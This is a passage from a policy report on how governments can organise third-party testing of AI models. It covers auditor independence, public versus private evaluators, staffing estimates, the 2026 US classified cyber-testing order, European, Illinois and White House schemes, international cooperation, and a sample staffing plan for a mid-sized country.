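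According to Bak-Coleman, two American heart associations let experts with ties to a relevant company, including a competitor, join discussions of treatment guidelines but not vote on the recommendations affected. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI engineer explain how a training system works while others choose the tests and write the conclusions.

Some conflict-of-interest rules would be easy to adopt. An evaluator can forbid staff to negotiate for a job with a developer while they are assessing it, and reassign anyone who receives an offer. It can also publish the names of its donors and its staff's recent employers. Rules about past employment need to be more flexible, at least until there are more evaluators to choose from.

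## What a country should do itself, buy or share

Rules about payment and conflicts of interest apply to whoever does the testing, but a government still has to decide which tests its own staff should run, which to buy from private firms and which to leave to another country's institute. Many firms can audit a ministry's hiring software for bias, but hardly any can test whether a model helps with biological weapons. Few governments would share secret intelligence about attackers with a private firm.

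### Lessons from nine industries

Stein and colleagues looked for a rule in nine existing auditing regimes, eight American and one European, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, medical devices, radio equipment and company accounts. Their logic has three steps:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is severe or uncertain, if checking the developer's claims is expensive, and if the auditor has to see sensitive information.
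2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it, or could build them most efficiently. A large number of routine audits favours private firms, which can expand faster than a public body.
3. Choose the auditor that fits, which may be a public body, a firm that the government appoints or, for well-understood risks with standard tests, a firm that the developer selects.

In nuclear cybersecurity, public officials help gather the evidence and judge the results themselves. Private parties do most audits of radio devices, because the potential harm is fairly low and there are too many devices for officials to check. For AI, Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies, or specialists appointed by those bodies, run the tests that need deep access to a model and concern dangers such as weapons. Private firms under public supervision could carry out governance audits, most security audits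 and tests that use standard question sets.

This is a sensible way to organise the decision, though the evidence for it is limited. The study describes how regulators divide the work but does not measure whether the division prevents harm. It classifies aviation as an industry with heavy public involvement, although Boeing employees certified most of the 737 MAX.

The first step also doesn't settle how critical AI audits are. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on its risks and market conditions. Credit ratings scored 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while advanced AI could score from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous it turns out to be. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about who should do the testing, even if they accept the same reasoning.

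### How many public evaluators

Stein and colleagues also estimated how many staff a public body would need. They divided the number of people doing audit work at American regulators by the revenue of the industry they regulate, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

The headcounts involve some guesswork. The aviation estimate of roughly 1,800 people assumes that a third of the 5,140 staff in one division of the Federal Aviation Administration worked on certification and inspection. It subtracts a fifth of those for enforcement and adds about 450 people from another division.

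The last column below repeats the calculation for a hypothetical AI industry with $100 billion in revenue.

| What the regulator audits | Audit staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to $25 billion | Scaled to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | About 40 | 66.67 | 1,250–2,000 | About 6,700 |
| Aviation | About 1,800 | 28.92 | 600–900 | About 2,900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 13.58 | 250–400 | About 1,400 |
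| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 6.54 | 100–200 | About 650 |
| Credit ratings | About 30 | 0.19 | Under 30 | About 20 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union may need hundreds of auditors if the risks are high. By their method, an industry four times as large would need four times as many auditors, which is hard to believe because a developer that doubles its number of customers doesn't have twice as many models to test. Wider use could make a failure more harmful and so justify more careful testing, but there is no reason for testing to increase in proportion to use.

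The study's own figures also count against the assumption. If staff numbers followed revenue, the ratios in the table would be similar, but the largest is about 350 times the smallest. The medical device industry has roughly three times the revenue of the aviation business in the comparison, but its regulator has fewer auditors. The nuclear ratio doesn't match its inputs, since 36 staff and $0.36 billion in revenue would give 100 per billion. Stein and colleagues call the estimates rough and accept that industry size may not reflect the demand for audits.

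It is better to estimate staffing from the work to be done. Stein and colleagues also asked 11 experts from developers, regulators, universities and non-profits what it would take to audit one model within one to three years if the risks were high. The experts mostly named four kinds of test: attacks by specialists, tests of what an AI agent can do and tends to do, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society. Each would take 10 to 100 people a month, or 40 to 400 person-months per model for all four. A body that tested 12 major models a year would therefore need 40 to 400 full-time staff.

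That range is very wide, and the experts answered in early 2024, before AI agents could do much of the routine work. But the number of staff needed depends on how many models are tested and how thoroughly, which a government can decide. Hundreds of staff seems a reasonable estimate for a country that wants to run every important test on every major model itself, which most countries don't need to do.

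Existing budget proposals would also cover hundreds of staff. Under the plan to enlarge CAISI, running costs would be $67–155 million a year. That would pay for about 220 to 520 people at an assumed $300,000 each, including overheads, if the institute spent nothing on computing. By comparison, the European Commission sought 50 people in its hiring campaign for staff to supervise the largest online platforms.

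### The case for mostly private auditors

Brundage and colleagues would rely much more on private auditors, both commercial and non-profit. They doubt that governments alone can supply enough expertise and staff or adapt quickly enough. A new non-profit "auditor of auditors" would supervise the private ones. The government would have the final say over its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Accreditation would come in tiers, with endorsements for specialities. Auditors that lacked some of the expertise for a job could subcontract or form a consortium.

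Private bodies can pay market salaries and hire in weeks, which many ministries can't. They can also work for several governments at once, so each country doesn't have to build its own team.

The main difficulty is that the government would still need people who can recognise a bad audit. It may need more specialists than supervisors in some other industries do, because checking whether testers got the most out of a new model is much harder than checking whether a credit rating agency followed a settled procedure. Technical staff make up at most a fifth of the American office that oversees those agencies, according to Stein and colleagues.

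Stein and colleagues found that regulators in aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity learned from years of access to companies' information. They then wrote more standard rules, and private auditors gradually took over some of the work. This suggests that a government could sensibly run the most dangerous AI tests itself while the methods are new, then hand each one over to private auditors once its staff can tell whether it is done well. If it outsources everything from the start, it may never learn to judge what it is buying. But a government that can't recruit skilled testers may have to outsource anyway, and hiring a good private team would be better than running a poor public one.

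### The American framework

The United States has kept its most sensitive testing inside the government. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told several agencies to design a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

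Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models.

Classification keeps the questions away from developers and lets the NSA base them on what it knows about foreign hackers. But the tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model poor at hacking but good at biology could go through the process without anyone examining its more dangerous abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short. The order also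 relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for testing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA controls both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't depend on money from developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

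This improvement would cost little because the centres already exist. They would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government, because they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. That would make it harder for them to resist a political decision than to catch a technical error.

### The lawsuit over secrecy

The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four agencies on 7 August for the text, the names of the participants, the terms on which they take part and the legal basis. It then sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint (2026) argues that the records will be useful only for weeks,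 because new models are already going through the secret process.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents.

Protect Democracy supports rigorous testing but warns in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* that the administration could use the process to reward some companies and punish others. The worry is reasonable because the administration had already restricted a model in June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access. That order doesn't show that anyone has misused the framework, however.

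The US government has a good reason to hide its test questions, but that reason doesn't apply to the list of participants or the legal basis. An attacker would gain little from these, while a developer, a foreign government or a member of Congress could use them to judge whether the process is fair. A country that copies the American design should publish the list and the legal basis and keep only the tests secret.

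### Requirements in Europe, Illinois and the White House accord

Other American and European schemes depend on evaluators outside government. Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

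| Scheme | Who has to take part | Who evaluates | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework under the June order | Nobody; developers volunteer | Government agencies | Cyber abilities, in classified tests |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers that sign the code | Qualified independent outsiders | Models, for serious risks |
| Illinois law SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A third party that the developer hires each year | Whether the developer complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks |
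| White House accord | The six companies that signed it; the pledges are voluntary | An external auditor that each company hires | Safety practices under the accord |

The European requirement comes closest to addressing whether a model is dangerous, because it calls for model evaluations by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" (quoted in Charnock et al.). The code's standard is at least 20 business days, about as long as the 30-day maximum in the American order.

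The Illinois audit is compulsory but sets an easier test. The law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor can confirm that a company has published and followed its framework even if the framework is weak. The developer also hires the auditor, the same arrangement that produced so many false reports about Gujarat's factories. Still, the audit would catch a company that ignored its own promises and give a regulator something to enforce.

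The accord adds little that anyone can enforce. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies now have a deadline for hiring an auditor but not for completing the audit.

### Whether demand will outrun supply

These schemes could require more evaluators than exist, depending on how thorough the evaluations have to be. Suppose six developers each release three major models a year. If a team of four spends four weeks on each model, the 18 evaluations will take 288 person-weeks, or about seven people working full-time for a year. If each model instead gets the full set of tests that Stein and colleagues' experts described, they will take between 60 and 600 people.

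A shortage of skilled evaluators is more likely to lead to shallow work than to missed deadlines, because developers will probably be able to find someone to sign a report. A consultancy with no experience of frontier models could supply a governance audit within weeks, and readers might not be able to tell it from a good one. Model launches also tend to come close together, so the few experienced teams could be idle one month and overwhelmed the next.

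Firms won't train evaluators for work that nobody has to buy, so phasing the requirements in seems better than waiting until there are enough evaluators. A law could first require a narrow audit that existing firms can do well, such as checking that a company followed its own framework, and add dangerous-capability tests on a published date two or three years later. In the meantime, each audit report should state how many people worked on it and for how long.

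### Sharing the work across borders

Ten governments and regional bodies already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network wrote its guide to good practice, NAAIMES (2026), for third-party evaluators who serve governments inside and outside the network.

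Joint tests save the most effort when each country contributes something the others lack. Suppose ten members each write 40 tasks about fraud in a language they know well, at one week per task. Each spends 40 weeks and gets the results of 400 weeks' work. Kenya made this kind of contribution in the 2025 exercise led by Singapore and Britain, when it provided Kiswahili test data. Members would have to follow the network's guide closely for the pooled results to be comparable.

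France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to settle first what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change it. They should then run light tests and go deeper only if these suggest a problem. For example, if a health ministry will buy a chatbot whatever its score on a chemistry test, a small institute shouldn't spend a month testing its chemistry knowledge.

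Singapore has concentrated on products in use. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot paired organisations that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. Its AI safety institute has also written about testing whole systems instead of the models inside them. Testers have to build a realistic environment and judge both the result and how the system reached it. This approach suits most countries because they have far more AI users than AI developers.

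The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents, among other subjects. A promise in the compact to share serious findings within a set number of days would help countries without developers much more than a statement that independent checks are important.

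Even friendly countries limit what they share with each other. The United States can't show most countries its classified tests, and a partner may share a conclusion without the evidence behind it. A government also has reasons to keep quiet about a flaw that its own spies could use.

### What a country without developers can borrow

A country with no frontier developer has little power to demand access to an unreleased model. It can still borrow a lot, including the British institute's testing software and the network's guide. Stein and colleagues suggest developing tests on open-weight models and then transferring the tests to closed ones. Published evaluations by foreign institutes and non-profits may be enough to judge whether a model's general abilities are dangerous, because a model that can write a working cyberattack in one country can do so in another.

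Safeguards carry over less well between countries and languages. Suppose a filter stops 99% of requests for scam messages in English but only 90% in a language that the developer rarely tested. The share of requests that get through will be ten times higher in that language, and an evaluator who works only in English won't find out. Local staff also know which scams people fall for and which bank a scammer would imitate.

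A country also has to test its own systems. A foreign institute can measure how well a model handles tax law in general, but it won't check whether a benefits chatbot gives correct advice under last year's amendment, or whether an AI agent with access to a water company's email could reach the controls of its pumps. These tests require local records and sometimes secret infrastructure plans, and few governments would send either abroad.

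A small country gets most of its bargaining power from procurement. A ministry can refuse to sign a contract unless the supplier agrees to provide a test version, report serious incidents, allow retesting after each major update and respond to findings by a deadline. Brundage and colleagues recommend putting audit requirements into public procurement, especially for health and defence. If several small countries used the same contract terms, suppliers would find it harder to ignore any of them.

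A government that buys an AI product is the customer, so its own tests of that product would not be fully third-party. Officials who have announced a purchase may want the product to pass, so the evaluators should report to someone outside the ministry buying it.

### A country with 40 posts to fill

Imagine a mid-sized country with its own language, no frontier developer and money for 40 evaluators. At an assumed $200,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $8 million a year, about an eighth of the lowest running cost in the plan for CAISI. The country could divide the posts like this:

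| Work | Posts | How to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI that the government buys | 12 | Do the riskiest tests and buy the rest |
| Testing safeguards in the national language | 6 | Do it at home and share the results |
| Testing whether AI agents could attack national infrastructure | 8 | Do it at home, with cleared staff |
| Testing frontier models for other dangers | 6 | Share it with foreign institutes |
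| Supervising private auditors | 4 | Do it at home |
| Law, security and following up findings | 4 | Do it at home |

Suppose ministries buy 200 AI systems a year and an assessment takes two people four weeks, or eight person-weeks. Twelve assessors who each work 44 weeks a year have 528 person-weeks, enough for 66 assessments. They could assess the 51 riskiest systems themselves, send the other 149 to private firms, and repeat 15 of the firms' assessments to check their quality. Four additional staff, working as supervisors, would have a little over a week for each of the firms' reports, enough to read it properly and question the auditor.

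The six people working on frontier models have 72 person-months a year. Even at the low end of the experts' estimate, a full set of tests takes 40 person-months, so the team couldn't fully test two models in a year. A single type of test takes 10 person-months, so the team could instead contribute one to each of about seven joint evaluations, which would give other institutes a reason to share their own results. Between joint evaluations, the team could rerun foreign institutes' published tests on open-weight models to check whether it gets similar results.

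Eight infrastructure specialists are justified, though that may seem a lot for a small institute. No partner is likely to build an imitation of this country's power grid, and an attack on the real one would hurt people here regardless of who developed the model. The team could borrow the sandbox software and build only the local network, preferably with engineers on loan from the power company.

The country should fill its 40 posts in stages. If it can find eight experienced people, some of them on loan from abroad, and each trains two newcomers, it will have 24 staff after a year. Some of the newcomers can then help train the remaining 16. Procurement tests are a sensible place to start because they need only a contract with the supplier and can save ministries from bad purchases within months. If staff stay for four years on average, ten will leave each year, so the country will need to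 keep training replacements.

The government should revise this plan if the country's circumstances change. If a local company began to train frontier models, the country would need many more people with deep access to them, and it could no longer rely on a foreign institute to have tested them first. If a partner stopped sharing, the six frontier specialists would be too few to replace its work. They could still tell ministers which risks nobody was checking any more, and the country could use its purchasing power to ask developers for the missing tests.
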